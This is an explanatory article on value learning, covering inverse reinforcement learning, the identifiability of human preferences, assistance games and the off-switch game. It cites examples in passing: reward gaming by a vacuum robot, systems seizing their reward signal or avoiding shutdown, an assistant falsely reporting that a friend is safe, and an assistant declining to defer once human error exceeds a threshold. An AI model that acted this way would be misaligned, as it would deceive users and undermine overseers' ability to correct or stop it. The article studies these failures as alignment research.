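# Value learning: AI systems that infer human values from behavior

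## The 2015 research priority and how inverse reinforcement learning works

Value learning is the proposal that an AI system should infer what people want from evidence, mostly their actions and choices, instead of pursuing an objective its designers fixed in advance. The evidence might be a person demonstrating a task, picking one of two options, or correcting a machine halfway through a movement. The system ("the assistant") uses this evidence to estimate what the person ("the human") wants, acts on that estimate, and revises it as more evidence comes in. Many research papers call the assistant a "robot", though it doesn't need a body.

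The case for learning human values from behavior starts with how hard it is to write a good objective by hand. A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number for how good it is. A policy determines which action an agent takes in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, and the machine uses trial and error to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

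Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook has an example of how this goes wrong. A designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it cleans up, but the robot can also empty its dirt container onto the floor. If the floor holds ten units of dirt, the robot earns ten for cleaning it once, and another ten each time it dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. A robot that maximizes reward will therefore dump and clean the same dirt over and over. The robot isn't malfunctioning. The designer wanted a clean floor but rewarded cleaning up dirt, which usually produces one.

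### What the 2015 document proposes

The vacuum cleaner appears again in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which Russell drafted with Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the physicist Max Tegmark. The paper became the basis for an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which supports research on beneficial AI. The paper has two versions, one dated January 23, 2015 and one published in that winter's *AI Magazine*. The magazine version reports nearly 7,000 signatures on the letter.

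"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argues for value learning in about a paragraph. It says that specifying human preferences explicitly may not be practical for future systems that act autonomously and powerfully across many domains. Its example is a utility function (another name for a reward function) that covers an entire body of law. Nobody knows how to write even a literal version, and a literal version would work badly anyway, because legislators expect people to apply the law flexibly, case by case. The magazine version adds that those people presumably already hold background values that an artificial agent may lack.

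An alternative to writing out the goal is to reward the system whenever it does well. The authors expect this to run into something like Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. A capable enough learner might manipulate its reward signal, or take control of it, and neglect the work the signal was meant to track. They conclude that researchers should look for ways to build systems that learn or acquire values while running.

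The document's only endorsement of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the reward function that an observed agent appears to be pursuing, is that it "may offer a viable approach". The document also lists two other approaches: methods that make different assumptions about how the observed person thinks, which the January version labels preference learning, and methods modeled on the way humans acquire ethical values. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion list, adds some doubts about learning ethics from human behavior, brains and writings. People may find it hard to inspect what the system has learned, and the system may misread context or overfit, meaning that it matches its examples closely but fails on new cases.

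"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divides work on robust AI into verification, validity, security and control. It places value learning under long-term validity, and sums up validity with the question "Did I build the right system?" The long-term section on control covers systems that avoid shutdown or gather resources because doing so helps with almost any goal. Russell later linked value learning to shutdown, but the 2015 paper treats them separately.

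In the January version, the observed actor is "assumed to be a reinforcement learner itself", while the magazine version calls it a "rational or nearly rational actor". The later wording fits the mathematics of IRL better, because most IRL methods treat behavior as a mostly successful attempt to get what the person wants. Someone still learning by trial and error tries bad options on purpose to find out what they are like, and an observer who mistook those experiments for considered choices would draw the wrong conclusions. The noisy-choice rule described below gives "nearly rational" a precise meaning.

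### Where the idea came from

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces an early form of the question in control theory to a 1964 paper by Kalman, who asked what function a given system's control law was designed to optimize. Russell raised the question for learning agents in a 1998 paper. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), he thought IRL could supply models of human and animal behavior, which are difficult to specify by hand.

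Russell also argued that a reward function transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does. Suppose a commuter turns left out of the driveway every morning. An assistant that has copied the policy "turn left" is useless when the road closes, but one that has inferred the goal "get to work quickly" can find another route.

Andrew Ng and Russell proposed algorithms for answering this question in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They characterized the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Because that set is large, they added a rule of thumb that favors the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. Two of their three algorithms require knowledge of the entire policy. The third uses a limited number of observed runs, which is closer to what an observer of real people would have.

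Helicopter flight was an early application that drew attention to the field. According to Arora and Doshi, researchers used IRL to infer an expert operator's preferences over 24 features of flight from recorded data, then used ordinary reinforcement learning on the inferred reward function to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced maneuvers. The 2015 document connected this engineering work, which aimed at skilled performance, to a separate literature about very capable AI, chiefly Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It cites the book both for the danger that a system will take control of its own reward signal and for a review of ways to specify goals indirectly.

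It also cites an early version of *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares argues that a system clever enough to understand what its makers intended will not necessarily act on it. People understand that sex evolved for reproduction, for example, but they still use contraceptives. So designers have to build in the motivation as well as the understanding. Soares compares this task to recognizing cats in video. Writing a rule for that by hand is difficult if not impossible, but engineers can train a recognizer on labeled examples. Perhaps they could train a system to rate outcomes in the same way.

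Soares treats IRL as one route to a machine that does what its operator means, but considers the existing versions insufficient. In one example, an operator's friend has to go into hiding. The assistant can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on making the operator's life nicer, and report that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may well prefer what they experience in the second case, but almost nobody who knew the facts would. Preferences over what a person sees can therefore differ from preferences over what happens, and an inference method has to learn the preferences over what happens.

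### From observed behavior to a belief about rewards

IRL begins with a record of behavior. Arora and Doshi use the example of cars merging on a freeway, where the record lists the cars' positions and speeds in each situation and what the driver did, such as braking or accelerating gently. In the classical setup, the assistant is also given the available actions and the likely results of each, but not the reward function.

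The assistant then needs a set of candidate reward functions. A common choice is a weighted sum of features:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Each φ measures a feature, such as speed or the distance to the next car, and its weight w represents how much the driver cares about that feature. Inferring the reward function now means finding the weights. This makes the problem manageable, but the inferred reward function can never include a feature the designer left off the list, however long the assistant watches. Later methods often replace the sum with a neural network.

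Next comes an assumption about how people choose. The simplest is that they always pick the best option. As Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) explain in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, each choice then acts as a hard constraint: whatever the human picked must have a reward at least as high as everything the human passed over. The trouble is that a single careless moment would rule out the true reward function for good. Researchers therefore usually assume that people choose well but noisily:

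P(option) = exp(β × reward of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward). This model is called Boltzmann rationality, and β, the rationality parameter, describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. For a fixed β, larger mistakes are less likely. With β = 1 and two options, a person picks the better one about 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and about 95% of the time if its reward is higher by 3.

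Jeon and colleagues derive this formula from a satisficer, someone whose choices are, on average, within some margin of the best. Among all the patterns of choice that fit that description, the formula gives the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that adds no further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists another justification, in which finding the best option takes effort, but notes that the rule has alternatives. In random-utility models, which are common in marketing research, people maximize a reward that random disturbances have shifted. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls the noisy-choice rule the standard model of human decision-making, and its proposal keeps the formula but lets β vary with the expected reliability of each judgment.

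In the last step, the assistant updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule. It multiplies its earlier belief in each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This shifts belief toward the candidates that made the observed choice likely.

Bayesian IRL performs this full update and gives a probability for every candidate. This often takes too much computation, so, as Jeon and colleagues note, practical methods approximate the update or find only the single reward function that makes the behavior most likely. Maximum-entropy IRL usually does the latter. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) for driving data, which they describe as noisy and imperfect. They used it to model drivers' route preferences and to infer destinations from partly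 completed trips.

Their method assigns probabilities to whole routes. Suppose the records show how much highway driving and how many sharp turns a driver's trips contain on average. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce those averages, and the method chooses the one with the highest entropy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, states that this distribution must be exponential, so a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. This is the same noisy-choice rule, with routes as the options and β absorbed into the size of the weights. The algorithm then searches for the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. Unlike the Bayesian version, it doesn't measure how unsure the assistant should be about those weights.

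### A worked example: tea or coffee

Suppose the assistant considers just two reward functions. Either tea is worth 1 more than coffee to the human, or coffee is worth 1 more than tea. It starts with even odds and assumes β = 1. The human then picks tea three mornings in a row.

| Candidate reward function | Belief before | Chance of one tea choice | Chance of three in a row | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
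| Tea is worth 1 more | 50% | 73% | 39% | 95% |
| Coffee is worth 1 more | 50% | 27% | 2% | 5% |

Each tea choice is e (about 2.7) times as likely under the tea hypothesis as under the coffee one, so three of them give odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, that the human prefers tea. The assistant should make tea but still expect the human to choose coffee on about 29% of future mornings, because under this rule even someone known to prefer tea picks coffee 27% of the time. If the human chooses coffee on the fourth day, the odds fall to e², and the probability that the human prefers tea drops to 88%.

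The result depends heavily on β, which the designer chose before the first cup. With β = 0, the human picks at random, so both hypotheses predict the choices equally well and the belief stays at 50% no matter how many mornings the assistant observes. With β = 2, the same three cups give odds of about 400 to 1. If the assistant assumes a perfectly rational human, one cup is enough to rule out one hypothesis. If the human then chooses coffee the next day, the assistant must rule out the other too, because neither hypothesis allows both choices.

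The calculation also assumes that both drinks were available. Jeon and colleagues warn that the assistant often has to guess which options a person was choosing between, and that a wrong guess can make the inference wrong. If the coffee machine was broken all three mornings, the human's choices carry no information about taste, but an assistant that does not know this will still arrive at 95%.

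## Why behavior alone does not determine a person's values

In the tea and coffee example, the assistant assumed β = 1, meaning that the human usually picks the better drink. If the assistant instead assumed that the human usually picks the worse one (β = −1 in the noisy-choice rule), then after seeing the human choose tea three times, it would put the probability that the human prefers tea at 5% instead of 95%.

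Watching for longer won't reveal which β is right. A tea lover with β = 1 and a coffee lover with β = −1, who tends to choose the drink they like less, both choose tea 73% of the time. An assistant that starts out undecided between them will therefore still be undecided after a thousand mornings. Almost anyone would rightly dismiss the coffee lover as absurd, but they could not have learned this from the choices themselves.

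This is a problem of identifiability, which is the question of whether the available evidence could single out one reward function. The evidence can fail to do so for several reasons, some of them harmless.

### Ambiguities that do no harm, or that more observation removes

Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change anyone's choices. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in dollars or cents in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behavior as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an assistant does not need to tell the two apart.

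Behavior over time can also leave a person's values undetermined. A reward function might add a bonus when someone enters a room and subtract the same amount when they leave. This gives no plan an advantage over any other, so behavior can't reveal the bonus. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the theorem that, for a noisily rational expert, behavior determines the reward function except for bonuses of this kind. The theorem assumes that the observer knows how the environment works and how steeply the expert discounts future rewards.

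If the expert always takes the best action, its behavior in one setting is consistent with many more possible values. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x, and some of those paths run through square y. The agent may value only x, or it may also value y a little. When the walls are moved so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that it values y too.

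Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design any environment needs few experiments to infer an agent's reward function, since the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The observer first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs. The observer then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. This recovers the reward function to any desired precision, apart from its units.

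Nobody can vary a person's circumstances freely enough to identify their values fully from behavior, but an AI assistant may not need to. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a 2022 proof that observing behavior in sufficiently different environments can guarantee that the inferred reward function transfers to new environments, even if some ambiguity remains.

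### When the planner is unknown

Amin and Singh's guarantee depends on the agent behaving optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behavior as the result of a hidden reward function R and a hidden planner p, which is the process (biases included) that turns a reward function into behavior. The human's policy is then π = p(R). The assistant sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

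They also assume that the assistant already knows the human's whole policy, including what the human would do in situations that never come up, so it has nothing left to learn by watching.

Even then, for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behavior alone therefore rules out no reward function at all. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs that fit any behavior perfectly. Here they are for someone who drinks tea every morning:

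| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the tea drinker |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: acts the same way whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Wants nothing, and drinks tea anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the human does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what happens, spills included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the human does, 0 for anything else | Wants anything but tea, and fails every morning |

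How badly could an assistant do if it acted on the wrong pair? Define the regret of a policy as the best achievable reward minus the reward the policy actually earns. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues:

largest regret of any chosen policy ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy at all

Both maximums are taken over every possible reward function. The bound follows from symmetry. If behavior can't rule out a reward function, it can't rule out its negative either, and a policy that does well on one does badly on the other. Suppose serving the wrong drink gives a loss of 1. An assistant that chooses by flipping a coin has an expected loss of ½ whichever drink the human prefers, and no policy can guarantee a lower one. This is a worst case, which the behavior doesn't rule out but doesn't make likely either.

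The usual response to a result like this is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function generates the behavior, so no pair that fits the behavior can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The degenerate pairs are close to that minimum because they need only a program for the behavior plus a few trivial instructions.

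Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible pair of planner and reward function from the same pair with both negated. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program and leave the behavior unchanged, but the negated reward function represents the opposite of the human's values.

Some of this argument is only semi-formal. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negating a planner take little code, though exactly how little is left to intuition. This gap seems minor for the mirror-image pair, since a language that needed a lot of code for a minus sign would be strange.

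The claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones has weaker support and is presented as a conjecture. A sensible pair would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to take a side on what counts as rational, even though people's answers vary between cultures and even when the same person is asked twice.

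*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests replacing the assumption of simplicity with the assumption that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Acting out of habit then counts as a way to save thought. This may well rule out the explanation that a person always picks the worst option, but only by assuming that people are trying to do well. Armstrong and Mindermann say an assistant needs assumptions of this kind, which they call normative assumptions. They connect them to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case cannot establish what ought to be. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share some normative assumptions.

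### Modeling biases, or learning them

One way to supply such assumptions is to model known biases explicitly. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modeled false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. Someone who discounts this way might choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days.

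In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person sets off for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store and gives in. Another person with similar tastes expects to be tempted and takes a longer route to avoid the store. The researchers' program infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. After seeing someone choose donuts twice and the cafe once, it gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. A model that did not account for giving in to temptation inferred a preference for donuts.

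A bare majority (54%) of the 50 people who saw the imaginary diner's three trips agreed with the model that the diner preferred the cafe. This figure measures agreement with human judges, since an imaginary diner has no true preference to check against. The inference rests on a normative assumption that the preference people have from a distance is the real one and that giving in to temptation is a mistake. The three trips are also consistent with the opposite reading, in which the tempting option is what the diner really values.

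A known bias can make inference easier. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person steers away from a hole regardless of the nearby rewards, so their behavior reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can tell which one is larger.

An assistant that assumes the wrong bias can infer the wrong values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An assistant that accounts for hyperbolic discounting but not for overoptimistic planning might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

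Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead, using a neural network and simulated people in small grid mazes. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to optimal or that the assistant already knows the true rewards for some tasks. They scored each inferred reward function by the share of the maximum true reward that an assistant using it would earn. Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated person, the scores were 67% for assuming perfect rationality, 80% for assuming noisy rationality, and roughly 86% to 90% for learning the planner.

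Without the near-optimal starting point or any known rewards, the network's score fell to about zero. Yet for a simulated person who always acted optimally, one version of this network predicted 72% of actions correctly in new mazes, compared with 64% for the version with the starting point. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the network predicted what people would do without inferring what they wanted.

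Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about their own method because neural networks plan imprecisely. When a simulated person chose optimally, an exact planner scored 98% and the learned planners scored about 86% or 87%. But the exact planner assumed error-free choices, and it scored only 9% on a noisily rational person, where learning from known rewards scored 91%. Real people would be a harder test than these simulations. The method also still requires a normative judgment, because somebody has to say which tasks people are good at, or what they wanted in the tasks with known rewards.

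### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

No model of human behavior will be exactly right, so it matters which errors an assistant can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies these errors for the standard models, assuming unlimited data. If the human follows the noisy-choice rule, the assistant can use any positive β and still rank every policy correctly. The size of β affects only how confident the assistant is while it learns, but the wrong sign reverses its ranking.

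If the assistant only needs to find the best policies, the guarantee also holds when the human follows any planner that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most likely. But if the assistant assumes the human is perfectly rational, any departure from perfect rationality can mislead it.

The normative assumption here is that what people do most often is best for them. It correctly rules out β = −1, but it is wrong about some ordinary people, such as the smoker Evans and colleagues mention, who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An assistant relying on Skalse and Abate's guarantee would conclude that smoking is best for this person and buy more cigarettes.

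In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate, which describes how much less a person values later rewards, can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one. An arbitrarily small error about how the environment works can do the same. On their scale, the distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if their rankings are opposite. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had supposed that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to a nearly correct reward function.

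The bonuses for entering and leaving a room cancel only at the correct discount rate. At even a slightly different rate, each visit leaves a remainder, which grows with the bonuses and has no upper limit. Skalse and Abate call their results a serious challenge to using inverse reinforcement learning to learn preferences. Their proofs show that such reward functions exist, but it is unclear whether ordinary people have them. Considering only plausible reward functions might avoid the problem, provided the true one is among them.

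Recent work adds more unknowns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for handling biases treat the human's policy as fixed, and instead studies people who are still learning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what range of actions remains possible when an observer doesn't know how the agent believes the world works.

Language models might supply some of the missing assumptions. Because language models would be poor models of people on their own, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes using their approximate grasp of concepts such as helpfulness inside more structured models of human decisions. The idea is promising because people often write about which choices were mistakes, but the paper does not test it. Those judgments vary between cultures, so someone would still have to decide which ones the assistant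 should use.

### Whether there is one reward function to find

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes the assumption, shared by all these methods, that the human has a reward function, even if behavior doesn't reveal it. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary in one country would decide it, and often it wouldn't. A reward function can't represent this because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

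A choice doesn't show whether the person had a preference between the options. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona. An observer would record a preference for Lisbon even if the person had none. Preferences also change. People often construct them from reasons and values while choosing, and may construct them differently in another context.

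In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) combines these objections with Hume's and adds that AI systems change the situations in which people apply their values. Suppose an assistant has learned to get a user's consent before acting. The user grows attached to it and approves things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets consent as originally defined, but that definition no longer captures what mattered about consent.

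Defenders of value learning can answer that every method needs a framework, and that a reward function is a workable one whose details the data can fill in. Spizzirri replies that choosing this framework is already a normative commitment, and a false one if values have no common measure. This objection is fair in principle but matters less for narrow tasks, and even *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts reward learning where people are willing to trade off their values.

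Another answer is to keep several reward functions, one for each value, or to give each option a range instead of a single number. The assistant can then recognize hard choices. Spizzirri objects that it must still act, so it has to weigh the values, pick arbitrarily, or ask the human. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* would have assistants follow norms suited to their social role instead of preferences, but *AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that such norms can conflict in the same way.

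Spizzirri mainly criticizes specifications that no longer change, which does not rule out an assistant that keeps learning. As Spizzirri says, asking the human about every decision would be impractical, but an assistant that can recognize hard choices would only need to ask about those.

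## Assistance games and the off switch

In the methods described so far, the assistant watches the human, infers a reward function and acts on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in this plan. The first is that an assistant that adopted the inferred reward function as its own would want the same things for itself that the human wants. For example, people's behavior in the morning often shows that they want coffee, so the assistant would want to drink coffee too. This is easy to fix by giving the assistant the permanent goal of maximizing the human's reward.

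The other flaw is that standard IRL assumes the human is simply doing the task, so it doesn't account for teaching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and let the assistant try, even if the first few cups were bad.

### A game with one reward function

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the assistance game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Its two players, a human and an assistant, both receive the human's reward. That reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both players know the probability distribution it was drawn from. In each round, both see the current situation, choose an action, and see what the other did.

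Because the human and the assistant share a reward function, both benefit when the human teaches and the assistant learns, so a designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the assistant's best policy in the special case where the human acts as if the assistant weren't there.

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) states the same idea in three principles, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) restate in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. The ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

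When two players each have private information, the time needed to find the best pair of policies can grow doubly exponentially, because each player has to consider everything the other might have seen. An assistance game is easier to solve because the only private information is θ. This lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both of them see. The coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for each possible θ.

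The game can be reduced to a single-agent problem, which is exponentially easier. The reduction also shows that the assistant needs only its current belief about θ and the current situation, not the whole history. The single-agent problem can still be too hard to solve in practice. The reduction also assumes a coordinator, which real people don't have, so the human and the assistant would have to arrive at matching policies by themselves.

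### When it pays to teach

In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant sees what the human made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and at the start every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples. An assistant using IRL would infer that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of that range (0.25), and make 90 staples. But the human hardly cares which kind they get, and would rather have 100 items than 90.

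| The human makes | Worth | The assistant then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Making one of each lowers the value of the human's own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the assistant's by 4.1. Whether this is worthwhile depends on θ. If the human makes two staples, the combined total is 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). If the human makes one of each, the combined total is 51 of each, worth 51 for any θ. These values are equal when θ = 41/92 (about 0.446), which is the lower limit for making one of each. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92 (about 0.554). Between these limits the human should make one of each, while someone working alone would do so only at θ = 0.5.

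Teaching helps only slightly here. The pair earns an average of 51.5 over all values of θ if the assistant ignores the human, 69 if the human acts as if alone, and about 69.3 if the human teaches.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward settings and either 3 or 10 features. The assistant estimated the rewards more accurately and performed better after demonstrations designed to teach than after efficient ones. In their illustration, the efficient demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the assistant learned little about the rest of the map.

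Teaching can matter much more than it does in the paperclip example. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and an assistant who take turns adding blocks to a stack two blocks high. A wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Someone building the wide shape must start at the side, while someone building the tall shape could equally well start at the side or on top. So when the human places a block at the side, an assistant using IRL doubles the odds it assigns to the wide shape.

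If the assistant initially gave the wide shape less than a one-in-three chance, doubling the odds still leaves the tall shape more likely, so the assistant puts the next block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human had started on top, the assistant would have added a block at the side and completed the tall shape anyway, so a human who wants the wide shape can't prevent this.

The solution is for a human who wants the tall shape to always start on top, which costs nothing. If the assistant expects this, a block at the side can only mean the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies whenever it gives each goal its own signal and signaling is free. (The paperclip game doesn't qualify, since the signal there costs 0.02.)

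The proof assumes that both players are fully rational and that the assistant's list of possible goals includes the true one. In AI safety, "corrigible" commonly describes an AI system that accepts correction, but here it means only that the human can steer the assistant to any goal on the list. The convention can also mislead the assistant if the human doesn't know it. A human who wants the tall shape might start at the side, making the assistant certain that they want the wide one.

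### The off-switch game

An assistant with a fixed objective has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. As Russell has put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study whether uncertainty about the objective removes this reason.

The assistant has three options for a possible action. It can take the action without asking, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10.

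| The assistant's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs at rate e | 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e | 6 − 10e |

Deferring to a human who judges perfectly is best because the human allows the action only when it is good. More generally, the paper's main theorem shows that if the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could be good or bad. This holds even if the assistant is very confident, although the advantage shrinks as its confidence grows.

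The result depends on the assistant treating the human's decision as evidence of whether the action is good. If the switch were instead triggered at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the assistant would do better to act immediately.

Human error weakens the case for deferring. In the example, deferring beats acting only while e is below 0.4, which is also the assistant's own chance of being wrong. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the assistant should defer only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it does. People would sometimes want an assistant not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

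A fixed error rate is a simplification, since people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper therefore uses the noisy-choice rule, although its β is the inverse of the one used here: 0 means a perfectly rational human and infinity means a random one. If the assistant's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then:

advantage of deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × P(the human overrules the assistant)

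Here s is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value. The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty, provided that the human is more likely to allow actions that are better for them. The second is what the assistant would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

Making the assistant as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. In the paper's simulations, the assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

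### How much error the assistant will tolerate

The tolerable error rate can be far lower than 40%. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example from Russell's book in which an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to the human, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that the human would want the hotel.

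Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and deferring to a perfect judge has an expected value of 40.5. If the human's answer is wrong with probability ε, the value of deferring falls to 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant should stop asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. This threshold is low because wrongly refusing a good hotel loses 45 on average, while wrongly accepting a bad one loses only 5.

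The error rate could easily exceed 1.2%, because the assistant might mishear people, or they might lie or be mistaken about what they want. But Neth assumes the same error rate for a wonderful hotel as for a mediocre one. Under the noisy-choice rule, people would rarely refuse the wonderful one, so the assistant could tolerate a higher overall error rate.

Neth also questions whether the assistant would value learning. The off-switch theorem resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximizes expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An assistant that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may turn down free information because it might be misleading. Exact updating also takes too much computation in general, so a realistic assistant should allow that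 it may update incorrectly, which can also make it rational to refuse information.

Neth concludes that deference depends on the assistant's prior (its beliefs before it sees any evidence), and that a good prior may be as hard to write down as a good reward function. This undermines a guarantee of deference but does not establish how often deference would fail. Neth sees no good reason to think failures would be extremely rare.

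Uncertainty is still necessary for an assistant to defer to a human, even if it isn't sufficient. Benavoli and colleagues model a human who sends the assistant comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The assistant estimates the human's reward function from these and decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. They prove that if the human sometimes errs and the assistant has no uncertainty, deferring is never the best choice. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, an assistant that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

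Benavoli and colleagues' proof assumes that both players know the correct prior and how noisy the human's choices are. They consider a shared prior unlikely in real applications and leave the case without one to future work.

### Fully updated deference

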